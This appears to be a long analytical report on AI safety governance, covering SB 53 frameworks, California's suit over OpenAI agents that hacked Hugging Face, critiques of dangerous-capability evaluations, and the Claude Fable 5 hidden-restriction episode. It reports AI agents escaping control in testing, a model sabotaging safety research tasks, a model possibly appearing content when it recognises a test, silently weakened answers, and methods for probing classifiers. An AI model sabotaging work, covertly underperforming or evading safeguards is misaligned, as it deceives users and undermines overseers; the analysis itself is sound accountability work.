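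Anthropic wrote a separate framework for SB 53 before OpenAI did. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework instead of submitting its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped the Responsible Scaling Policy's central promise to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety standards.

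Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company couldn't make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, wrote that it created enormous pressure to declare that a model lacked a dangerous capability, because admitting to one could force a very costly slowdown. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result, but a strict promise can make a company less candid in its test reports.

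The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that SB 53 is right to let companies decide what their safety frameworks contain, because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to define good standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical rules but doesn't want companies to write them either. Gallagher points to accounting, where an independent board sets the standards under a federal regulator, but AI has no such board. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks.

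### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026, subpoenaed the company on September 30, and sued it on November 16. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that the case centres on the Hugging Face attack, in which about 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

The cover page of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Bonta did not bring the suit as an SB 53 enforcement action, but the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle form part of a case under that law.

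In the introduction to the suit, Bonta accuses OpenAI of having "failed to comply with its own internal policies", the same kind of charge the Midas Project had been making since February. But he doesn't mention the group or the wording of the Preparedness Framework there, and news accounts of the suit don't connect it with the group's allegations. The critics may have helped draw the state's attention to OpenAI's promises, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

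According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reported that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. Outside experts could not have found the others, which were Bonta's most damaging evidence, by comparing OpenAI's framework with its system cards. The state says it still doesn't have the full story. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Bonta accusing the company of answering his subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

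OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that it had published technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with the state (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

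The state wants court orders making OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its commercial arm. SB 53 allows a much larger fine, but even $1 million would be trivial for a company that investors valued at $730 billion earlier in the year. An order to change OpenAI's testing would probably matter more.

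The suit overlaps with the February allegation on one point, OpenAI's internal monitoring. Bonta says that OpenAI missed signs of trouble for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later. In February the Midas Project had objected to missing safeguards for internal use, and OpenAI had admitted that its internal monitoring worked only after the fact. The group had therefore identified a similar weakness five months before the attack. Meeting its demand may not have prevented the attack, however. The disputed safeguards covered models that OpenAI's staff used in their work, whereas the agents that hacked Hugging Face were experimental versions in a security test, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes protections from such models.

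## Whether AI test results support the safety conclusions drawn from them

A company can publish a system card on time, follow its safety framework and still claim more than its tests support. This fault is harder to spot than a missing report because a critic has to judge, for example, what a model's score on a virology quiz implies about whether it could help someone make a weapon.

### From threat to conclusion

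When a company claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, its argument has five steps:

1. Threat: who might do what with the model's help. One of Anthropic's concerns in 2025 was that a model might help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a biological weapon.
2. Test: a task that stands in for the threat, since nobody can test the real thing.
3. Score: how well the model did, given the tools, prompts and number of attempts the testers allowed.
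4. Threshold: the score at which the company would start to worry.
5. Conclusion: whether the model has the capability, and so which safeguards it needs.

A company that releases a model on the basis that it is below a threshold also implies that its tests were good enough to show this. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) lists these as separate kinds of safety claim.

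Most of these tests are "rule-out" evaluations, a term Anthropic used in its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. If the model does badly enough, the company concludes that the model lacks the capability. In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024), Luca Righetti explained that this works only if the test is clearly easier than the real task and the model clearly fails it.

Righetti wrote about o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI had concluded that the model couldn't give novices meaningful help with biological and similar weapons, because novices would also need hands-on laboratory skills. It cited three multiple-choice tests. On ProtocolQA, which asks for the mistakes in laboratory instructions, the final model scored 81 percent. Experts using Google had scored about 79 percent, but OpenAI didn't mention this. On a test of little-known practical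 knowledge, a near-final version scored 69 percent, and OpenAI gave no expert score. The only clear gap was on a set of DNA-cloning problems, where the model scored 39 percent and experts scored 60. But those problems were meant for professional research, so a model could fail them and still help a novice.

### Stein-Perlman's objections

Zach Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website that grades AI companies on safety. In 2025 he started a second site about the companies' dangerous-capability evaluations. In *I made a new safety scorecard*, he described it as "approximately the only analysis" of the subject he knew of. That June he summarised his findings in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*.

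His main complaint was that companies didn't explain why they considered a model safe when it often seemed to do well on their tests. Google DeepMind concluded, partly from open-ended testing by experts, that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, but it published results only from six multiple-choice tests. Readers couldn't tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than a human expert, or thought it was safe even if it was stronger.

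Anthropic gave Opus 4 stronger safeguards as a precaution but didn't give them to the smaller Sonnet 4, repeatedly pointing out that it was less capable. Stein-Perlman objected that a model can be weaker than a possibly dangerous one and still be dangerous. One set of results in the card, from tests on long virology tasks, supports his objection. Anthropic had decided that a score below 50 percent would rule the capability out, a score above 80 percent would rule it in, and anything between would need further evaluation. Sonnet 4 scored 55 percent on one task and 64 percent on the other, and Anthropic reported only that these scores were below 80 percent. It had other evidence, including three days of probing by biosecurity specialists, but didn't explain how it settled the question.

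Stein-Perlman also complained that the companies mostly didn't say what result would have changed their conclusions. For example, OpenAI wrote that its models couldn't "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking puzzles, though its Deep Research tool had solved 70 percent of them. The company never said what percentage would be sufficient.

OpenAI's conclusion about hacking had better support than this suggests. Its *o3 and o4-mini system card* describes two simulated networks, one of them deliberately easy, with a password left in a plain text file. Neither model could break into either network unless the testers supplied part of the attack code. Righetti had asked for this kind of result, a clear failure on an easy test. The evidence is still limited, because the easy network got only 16 runs in each set-up. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, 16 failures out of 16 are compatible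 with a success rate of up to about 17 percent per run.

The last objection was about elicitation. Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of a set of AI research tasks, while the evaluator METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic noted that the scores weren't directly comparable. Meta had concluded from its own hacking tests that its models were far from dangerous, but other researchers used better methods to raise the score on one set of those tests from 5 to 100 percent. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that Meta's model wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests hadn't shown that.

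Sometimes the score depended on how many attempts the company counted. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its AI research test, then recalculated the result to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Counting several attempts can be fairer when users can tell which answer is right, as programmers often can by running the code. On a test of unusual biology questions, Anthropic found that Opus 4 averaged 0.45 but scored 0.81 if only the best of 30 answers to each question counted. Anthropic used the average because someone planning an attack couldn't tell which answer was right.

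Stein-Perlman concluded that the models were substantially, and sometimes massively, more capable than the companies reported. That went beyond his evidence, since he admitted that his examples were cherry-picked and that outsiders didn't have enough information for a systematic analysis. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has since described most AI risk evaluations as biased in the same direction, towards underestimating the worst risks.

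### Why o3 stayed below "High"

Stein-Perlman's first example was o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is "High" in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before releasing such a model, according to a table in its *Deep research* card. OpenAI wrote that several tests showed its models "on the cusp" of this level, but it rated o3 below High, a rating that drew on four tests.

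| Test | Expert scores | o3's result |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions on the five stages of making a biological weapon | None given | A version without safety training scored above 20 percent at every stage. OpenAI said the test was "reaching saturation" |
| 350 multiple-choice questions on virology experiments | Average 40 percent | 59 percent |
| 108 written questions on faulty laboratory instructions | Median 42 percent, consensus 54 percent | Only a version with web access and no safety training beat the median. None reached the consensus |
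| Multiple-choice questions on little-known practical knowledge | 80th percentile 63 percent, consensus 80 percent | Between the two |

Stein-Perlman wrote that on the last three tests o3 matched or substantially outperformed the experts. o3 did beat the experts on the virology test, but so had the much older GPT-4o. On the practical-knowledge test, o3 did better than about four in five individual experts but worse than their consensus. On the test with faulty instructions, the version of o3 that OpenAI sold did worse than the median expert.

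He was still right that the results didn't rule out the High level. OpenAI described its evaluations as a lower bound on what the models could do, because better prompts or tools might bring out more. Results below the High threshold therefore wouldn't show that the models' full capabilities were below it. OpenAI also didn't say which combination of scores would have earned a High rating.

But the results didn't show that o3 had reached the High level, either. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review of eight AI companies for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) argued that low scores on such tests are reassuring but high ones are ambiguous. A quiz can't measure hands-on skills, and someone who answers every question correctly still needs a laboratory. They suspected that sceptics overstate these obstacles, but concluded that the tests didn't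 provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. Because the evidence was inconclusive, o3's rating depended mainly on whether OpenAI had to show that the model was safe or its critics had to show that it was dangerous.

### What a trial with 8 to 10 people per group can show

Testing people as they use a model is a better way to find out whether it helps them. In an article by its testing team, Anthropic argued that a quiz isn't enough and that the fair comparison is with what people can already do using the internet. The Opus 4 system card includes such a trial. Groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

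The control group averaged 25 percent (± 13), the group with Opus 4 averaged 63 percent (± 13), and the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42 percent (± 11). Anthropic divided each model group's average by the control group's to get the "uplift", which was 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. It considered an uplift of up to 2.8 acceptable. An uplift of 5 or more would "create significant additional risk".

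Ho and Berg noticed that no group could reach the upper threshold of 125 percent (five times 25 percent) unless the scale went above 100. Anthropic didn't give the scale's range. The lower threshold is 70 percent, which a group could reach.

Anthropic also didn't say what the ± figures meant. They could be the standard deviation (how much individual participants differed), the 95 percent margin of error for the average, or the standard error, which is about half that margin. If the standard errors of the control and Opus 4 averages are a and b percentage points, the relative uncertainty of the uplift is roughly

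s = √[(a/25)² + (b/63)²],

and a 95 percent interval runs from 2.52 × e^(−1.96s) to 2.52 × e^(1.96s), where 2.52 is 63 divided by 25. If ± 13 is a margin of error, for example, a and b are both about 6.6, s is about 0.29, and the interval is 1.4 to 4.4. The same method gives the other figures in this table.

| Meaning of ± | Uplift from Opus 4 | Uplift from Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, with 8 people per group | 1.7 to 3.7 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
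| 95 percent margin of error | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.5 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

All three intervals for Opus 4 include 2.8, so Anthropic was right to conclude that the result was too close to the limit to rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

Anthropic released Sonnet 4 without ASL-3 safeguards. Whether the trial rules out an uplift above 2.8 for this model depends on what the ± figure represents. It does if the figure is a standard deviation, but not if it is a margin of error or a standard error, and the approximation is rough for such small groups. The participants also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the final one. On the other hand, every participant made at least one critical mistake, so even a high-scoring plan might not have worked.

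Stein-Perlman called this trial's thresholds absurd, as well as the threshold for a set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Anthropic's threshold for concern on those questions was a model matching or beating the experts on more than 80 percent of them. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each beat the experts on 17 of the 33, which Anthropic called "well below the threshold of concern". But an additional expert would presumably beat the others only about half the time, so a model could perform like an expert and still fall well short of the threshold. Anthropic was worried about novices getting expert-level help from a model, so a lower threshold would have suited the threat better.

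The way a company analyses a trial can also affect its conclusion. In an earlier study, OpenAI gave GPT-4 to experts and students and measured how well they did at five stages of planning a biological attack. OpenAI treated the stages as five separate tests, applied a correction that made the standard for statistical significance five times stricter, and reported no significant effect. Lawrence Chan, who works on AI evaluations, argued in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) that the stages were parts of one task and that the combined improvement among experts was significant.

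### Reviews of many cards

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues published the most systematic comparison. They checked the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a reporting standard they had helped write. For most tests, two of the three researchers scored the report independently, and all three settled any disagreements. They sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams, who could object before publication.

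One or more companies had at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, and eight of those fully. But the companies were inconsistent. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its test on faulty laboratory instructions, but only 8 of 22 for its long written questions. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The companies couldn't have aimed for these criteria, because STREAM came out after their reports. STREAM also measures what companies disclose rather than how well they reason, so a company could meet every criterion and still draw the wrong conclusion. It doesn't cover human trials like the one in the Opus 4 card.

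The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, has compared more companies in less detail. According to its *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic was the only one of seven companies that had reported a trial with human participants by July 2025. The institute later compared eight companies. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 for help with biological and chemical weapons but gave no details of its methods. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba described no tests for biological weapons, hacking or automated AI research.

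These reviews don't always agree, even on matters that should be easy to check. The institute said Google had reported human and expert baselines for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas Reed and colleagues found that Google had compared the model only with other Gemini models. The reviewers may have used different documents, but anyone relying on a scorecard should also read the model card.

Simula compared the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card with other cards and found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the best benchmark results because those results depended on private test software, very large computing budgets or settings that customers couldn't use.

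Simula was most concerned about results that had got worse. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to sabotage safety research tasks. The new model was also worse at resisting hidden malicious instructions and at handling conversations about self-harm. Anthropic had included all of this in the card, but Simula thought it had played the results down under a reassuring headline. Simula's own summary gave the sevenfold increase without the underlying rates, so its readers could not tell whether the rate had risen from, for example, 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%. Simula found similar declines in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors in some areas.

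### From missing capabilities to working safeguards

In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman (2025) reported that by August 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all started saying their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. The companies now argued instead that their safeguards would stop people from misusing or stealing the models. Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their filters worked. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its filters, and he found xAI's claims dubious.

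Outsiders are less able to check this argument, because they can try to get past a filter but can't inspect a company's defences against theft. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported in April that even an official tester, the UK's AI Security Institute, had been unable to verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem that let users bypass them, and that outside testers it had engaged had confirmed the fix. Transformer concluded that the public had to rely on OpenAI's word that the problem was fixed.

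Stronger filters also make it harder for outsiders to measure what a model can do. In June 2026, *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Fable 5 scored 93 percent on a standard benchmark of graduate-level science questions, but only 56 percent if testers counted refusals as wrong answers. Most outsiders couldn't test the less restricted Mythos 5 instead.

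Reviewers who concentrate on what has changed since the previous card, as Zvi Mowshowitz does in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, can also miss a gradual decline. Anthropic warned in the Opus 4 card of a "frog-boiling effect", in which small steps from one model to the next hide the fact that a model has crossed an important threshold.

Anthropic still compares models in this way. In its Opus 5 card in July 2026, Anthropic argued that the new model showed no new worrying tendencies and was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had rated as posing very low alignment risk. This is better reasoning than the comparison Stein-Perlman had criticised, because Anthropic compared Opus 5 with a model it considered safe. But the argument depends on the earlier rating being right, and by September Anthropic rated the risk from Fable 5's successor higher.

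### The companies' replies

The companies most often defend withholding details by saying that some would help an attacker. In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic wrote that it withheld some thresholds and results for this reason but shared its complete assessment with outside testing partners. This is a good reason to keep the questions and grading scheme for the weapons-planning trial private. But as Ho and Berg pointed out, companies also leave out harmless information, such as the range of possible scores. Explaining what ± means would also be harmless.

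Companies have ways to handle the details that really are dangerous. Reed and colleagues suggested blacking out the pathogen's name in a sample question, or having an independent body check the full results and publicly vouch for them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that companies could show full test transcripts to outside evaluators, who might notice wrong methods or misleading results. It also suggests that companies could restrict access to the riskiest reports.

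Companies also prefer to weigh all the evidence together instead of committing to a fixed score. Reed and colleagues accepted that this can be reasonable, since the science is young and a single test can be misleading. They asked only that companies publish in advance an example of results that would raise the companies' estimate of the risk. OpenAI already sets "indicative thresholds" internally, so it should be able to publish them with little difficulty.

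One of Stein-Perlman's readers defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that even a very high score is weak evidence of real usefulness because current tests don't require a model to remember things over long periods or learn from experience. But the reader couldn't understand why, in that case, Anthropic had treated Opus 4 as possibly dangerous and Sonnet 4 as not.

Outsiders lack context, and Anthropic may have had a good explanation for the gap between its score and METR's. Stein-Perlman acknowledged this but said Anthropic should have given the explanation. He also doubted that test results affected companies' decisions much. The Opus 4 release is evidence against that, because Anthropic cited its test results when it imposed stronger safeguards before it was sure the model needed them.

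### What changed in later cards

OpenAI filled one of the gaps Righetti had found when it included expert scores for the test of little-known practical knowledge in its card for the full version of o1, which followed o1-preview. The median expert score was 57 percent, and the consensus score was 80 percent. By the time of o3, OpenAI had also replaced the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA with harder questions that required written answers, and had 19 scientists with doctorates take the test for comparison. The timing is consistent with Righetti's post having influenced these changes, but OpenAI may already have been planning them.

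OpenAI's handling of inconclusive results changed more. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, a model that could carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High in biology. OpenAI said this was a precaution and acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. If it had applied the same rule to o3 three months earlier, o3 would probably have been treated as High too.

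Stein-Perlman's post had come out the month before, but it was probably not the cause. OpenAI had already predicted in the o3 card that its models would cross the threshold soon. On June 18 its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told Axios that the company expected some of o3's successors to reach the High level. Anthropic had also taken a precautionary step with Opus 4 in May, before the post appeared. The companies were mostly responding to stronger models, and none conceded that the earlier ratings had been wrong.

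Anthropic revised the Opus 4 card in July and September 2025 but did not change the uplift thresholds. For Mythos Preview, a model it described in April 2026, it reported a different measure, the average number of critical mistakes participants made in a virology trial. *Section 2*, a reader's notes on the Mythos Preview card, gives averages of 4.3 with that model's help and 6.6 with an older model's. Counting mistakes avoids the problem of a threshold that no group could reach. Anthropic also kept the 80 percent mark for its two long virology tasks, and Mythos Preview passed it on both, with 81 and 94 percent.

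Factual mistakes get much quicker attention. The day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, and removed a quotation that came from a different model. Two days after the Fable 5 card came out, Anthropic fixed mislabelled charts and credited an organisation that contributed to the virology test.

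## Claude Fable 5: a hidden restriction found in a 319-page system card

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. On page 13 of the system card, it disclosed that the model would deliberately give weaker help to some people working on AI, without telling them. By late Wednesday evening, readers of the card had got Anthropic to apologise and promise to make the restriction visible.

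### The restriction missing from the launch post

Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), listed the subjects on which Fable 5 would be restricted: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen each request. If they detect one of these subjects, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. "Users will be informed whenever this occurs," the company wrote.

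In Section 1.5 of the card, Anthropic described a fourth restriction. It had added measures to "limit Claude's effectiveness for requests targeting frontier LLM development", or work on the most advanced large language models. Its examples were the systems that prepare and run a model's initial training, the infrastructure for training across many computers, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay posted on LessWrong the day after the launch, reproduces the original.

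Anthropic wrote that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user." It would alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activity as it worked, or apply small trained changes to the model itself, rather than have Fable 5 hand the request to another model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

| | Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation | Frontier AI development, June 9 | Frontier AI development, after the reversal |
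|---|---|---|---|
| What the user gets | An answer from Opus 4.8 | A weakened answer from Fable 5 | An answer from Opus 4.8, or a refusal |
| Does Anthropic tell the user? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Where Anthropic first announced it | Launch post | System card only | Public statement |
| Anthropic's estimate of its reach | Under 5 percent of sessions | About 0.03 percent of traffic | None in the revised passage |

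### How the passage spread

Jonathon Ready's post *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* drew attention to the passage. Willison (2026) linked to the post at 12:37 a.m. on June 10 and added a longer excerpt from the card. He thought it was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind. Programmers discussed Ready's post on the forum Lobsters, in a thread started by reissbaker. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the backlash on social media had begun within hours of the release.

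The critics were reacting to what Anthropic had written in the system card, and did not need to catch the model giving a weakened answer. Some news reports obscured this. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* said researchers had noticed the model quietly rerouting requests to a lesser one, although Anthropic had explicitly ruled out rerouting in the card.

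### Who objected, and why

Nathan Lambert, who works on open models that anyone can download and modify, responded on launch day with *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* in his newsletter, Interconnects. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to openly restrict biology and cybersecurity requests, even if the filters frustrated people. But he wrote that he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field, building models. He asked why Anthropic didn't use a classifier to downgrade AI research requests too, and Anthropic adopted that solution the next day.

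Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, attacked the safety argument. If Anthropic wanted to slow AI development, he wrote, it should stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else have it. He claimed that the frontier then couldn't advance "by definition". That isn't quite right, because a rival could use the model to build a better one. His complaint about unequal treatment was stronger, because Anthropic reported in the same card that its staff used Mythos 5 extensively and that AI assistance was giving its work "a meaningful acceleration".

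Safety researchers worried that the restriction would affect their own projects, because much of their work, such as studying how training shapes a model's behaviour, resembles frontier development. The LessWrong essay reports that almost none of the author's friends in the field could tell whether it would apply to them, so they were reluctant to use Fable 5 at all. Readers also pointed out that if an outsider's benchmark score was lower than Anthropic's, the company could now blame the hidden restriction. The policy analyst Dean Ball feared wider damage. Goldman quotes him as writing that the policy strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

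Paying customers had a simpler objection. One programmer on Lobsters wrote that people who pay for an AI's work already risk getting something useless, but that a provider who deliberately withholds the service is committing fraud. Another was annoyed that Anthropic had left the restriction out of the launch post, which far more people would read than the system card. One commenter there thought the company deserved less criticism because "at least they admit doing this".

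Some critics exaggerated. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, joked that the model would become "a bit dumb" at the AI part of Alzheimer's research. The restriction's stated target was much narrower, although nobody outside Anthropic could check how narrowly it worked in practice. Many people also called the restriction "sabotage", which suggested that the model would insert errors, but Anthropic had written only that the model would be less effective.

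### The case for hiding it

The LessWrong essay gives a serious defence of the policy before criticising it. Recent models can speed up the development of new ones, and a competitor that uses Fable 5 to build an equally dangerous model may not add comparable safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already forbid using Claude to build competing models, but a technical restriction also affects companies that would ignore the terms. Violators are hard to identify because AI developers everywhere use Claude to write code.

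Secrecy makes such a restriction harder to evade. The UK's AI Security Institute had recently published an automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers that repeatedly rewords a request, checking each time whether the classifier flags it. An attacker who sees a refusal knows at once that the attempt has failed. If the restriction is hidden, the attacker gets a plausible answer and has to work out whether it is worse than it should be.

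A reader of the essay suggested that the attacker could get round this by first sending requests that were certain to trigger the restriction, then treating any later answer no better than the answers to those as a failure. Another reader replied that this would be slow if even the unrestricted model did brilliant work only occasionally. If it did so on one attempt in ten, then by the rule of three the attacker would need about 30 attempts without a brilliant answer to be 95 percent confident that a particular wording had failed. If the refusal was visible, one attempt would be enough. Sending so many suspicious requests would also give Anthropic a better chance of noticing.

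But an honest researcher checking whether Anthropic was restricting their work would have to make the same 30 attempts, probably without knowing how often the unrestricted model succeeds. The restriction may have affected only 0.03 percent of requests, but everyone doing similar work had reason to wonder whether it had caused a disappointing answer.

The essay also asks why, if secrecy works so well, Anthropic didn't use it against cyberattacks, which seem more dangerous. Its own example suggests an answer. Fable 5 could pretend to search a program for security holes and report finding none. This might frustrate a criminal, but it would also mislead a security engineer into thinking the program was safe.

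Secrecy also prevents users from reporting mistakes, because they don't know when they have triggered the restriction. Anthropic's filters have a history of blocking harmless requests, and complaints have helped the company improve them. Anthropic could also widen the restriction later without anyone outside noticing.

### What the apology changed

*Wired* first reported the reversal. Anthropic apologised and told the magazine it had made "the wrong tradeoff". A fuller statement, reproduced in Willison's (2026) *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, confirmed much of the defence the essay had guessed at. Anthropic said it had wanted to release the model quickly, and visible safeguards take time to make robust because people can probe them. It could target invisible safeguards more narrowly and expected "very few false positives".

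Anthropic kept the restriction but made it visible. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 now answers restricted requests, and the app notifies the user. Programmers who use Claude through their own software get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up another model to answer instead. Anthropic revised the system card on June 11 and recorded the change in a log at the front.

The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. A commenter on the LessWrong essay soon reported one, having been moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published AI paper. The work was good enough, the commenter said, that they wouldn't have noticed the switch without being notified. Other complaints that week concerned the older filters. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question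 "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade on Wednesday, though the model later answered it normally.

Outsiders had little time to judge the new arrangement. Anthropic suspended access to both models on June 12 because of a US export-control order and had restored access to Fable 5 by July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

Anthropic also gave a new reason for the restriction, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*) that it wanted to keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips. The concern is plausible, but Anthropic did not mention it in either version of Section 1.5, where it wrote about competitors with weaker safeguards.

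Many critics were only partly satisfied. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether. Lambert praised the quick change but wrote that it did not fully restore trust. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, objected even to an open restriction, comparing it to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to write competing programs.

### Why Anthropic gave way so quickly

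Judged by its effect, this outside criticism was very successful. Within two days of the release, Anthropic had answered the critics, corrected the document and announced a change to the product. But the critics had several advantages.

Anthropic disclosed the restriction itself, in the system card. Without that disclosure, a researcher who got a poor answer would have had little reason to suspect anything but an ordinary failure, and no easy way to prove that a restriction had caused it. Readers of the LessWrong essay wondered why the company had disclosed it. One suggested that a whistleblower's revelation would have done far more damage than an admission. The episode shows that people read these cards closely enough to find an awkward paragraph, but not that they can find something a company has left out. The uproar may also make companies less willing to disclose similar restrictions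 in the future.

The change was also easy to make, because Anthropic already had a visible way of handling the other restricted subjects and could extend it to this one. Anthropic accepted more false positives and a greater risk of probing, but it didn't have to delay the model, retrain it or give up the restriction.

Many of the critics were customers, and some built competing models. Their interest in unrestricted access helps explain why so many complained at once and why Anthropic listened, though it doesn't make them wrong. The company had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing just over a week earlier. Lambert and Howard had also long been committed to open AI development, and the hidden restriction gave them a good example to use in arguing for it.

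Anthropic also required users to let it keep all prompts and answers from Fable 5 for 30 days so that it could detect attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the model for this reason. Despite pressure from customers, Anthropic left the requirement in place when it reversed the hidden restriction. Dropping the requirement would have weakened the safeguards on which the release depended.

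### Other weaknesses in the same card

The same card contained problems that mattered more for judging the model's safety. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not automate AI research, and wrote in its summary that METR's testing was "consistent with this conclusion". METR had tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that the tasks could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR thought the model probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information from Anthropic.

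Anthropic's own tests were no more conclusive. Mythos 5 passed the thresholds for top human performance on all but one of the research tasks that Anthropic had once used to rule out a dangerous level of ability. The company acknowledged that these tasks no longer supported its conclusion. It relied mainly on its staff's experience that the model was far from replacing senior researchers, and on measurements suggesting that progress had not sharply accelerated. Outsiders could check little of this evidence. Neither of Fortune's reports on the outcry mentioned the problem, and Anthropic's change logs of June 11 and June 25 list no changes to these passages.

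Specialists did criticise other parts of the card. Simula objected that it presented worsened results in a reassuring way. *Fable and Mythos*, a review published while the models were unavailable, questioned the section on model welfare, which concerns whether an AI might have experiences that matter morally. Anthropic had reported that early versions of the hidden restriction caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model, but that the launched version did not increase distress. The reviewer doubted this because the model's internal signs of emotion had looked happier when an interviewer claimed to come from Anthropic's welfare team, so training might have taught the model to appear content when it recognised a test. The reviewer also offered a more innocent explanation, that the model was relieved not to be dealing with a distressed user.

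In the two change logs, Anthropic recorded no change to its welfare tests or to the results that concerned Simula. It corrected small factual errors, including a description of a grading method it had not yet used for the published scores. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Anthropic could show users a notice almost immediately, whereas better tests of welfare or research ability could take months. But fewer people also supported those criticisms, and in those cases no customers had lost anything they were paying for.

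## Why some outside criticism worked and some did not

Readers of the Fable 5 system card got a correction within two days. The experts who objected to the Titan submersible in 2018 had achieved nothing by the time it imploded in 2023. Most other cases fall between these two. In the table, the cost of the fix includes any sales or publicity the company would have lost.

| Case | What outsiders could see or test | Timing | Who carried it further | Cost of the fix | Critics' errors | Highest level reached |
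|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
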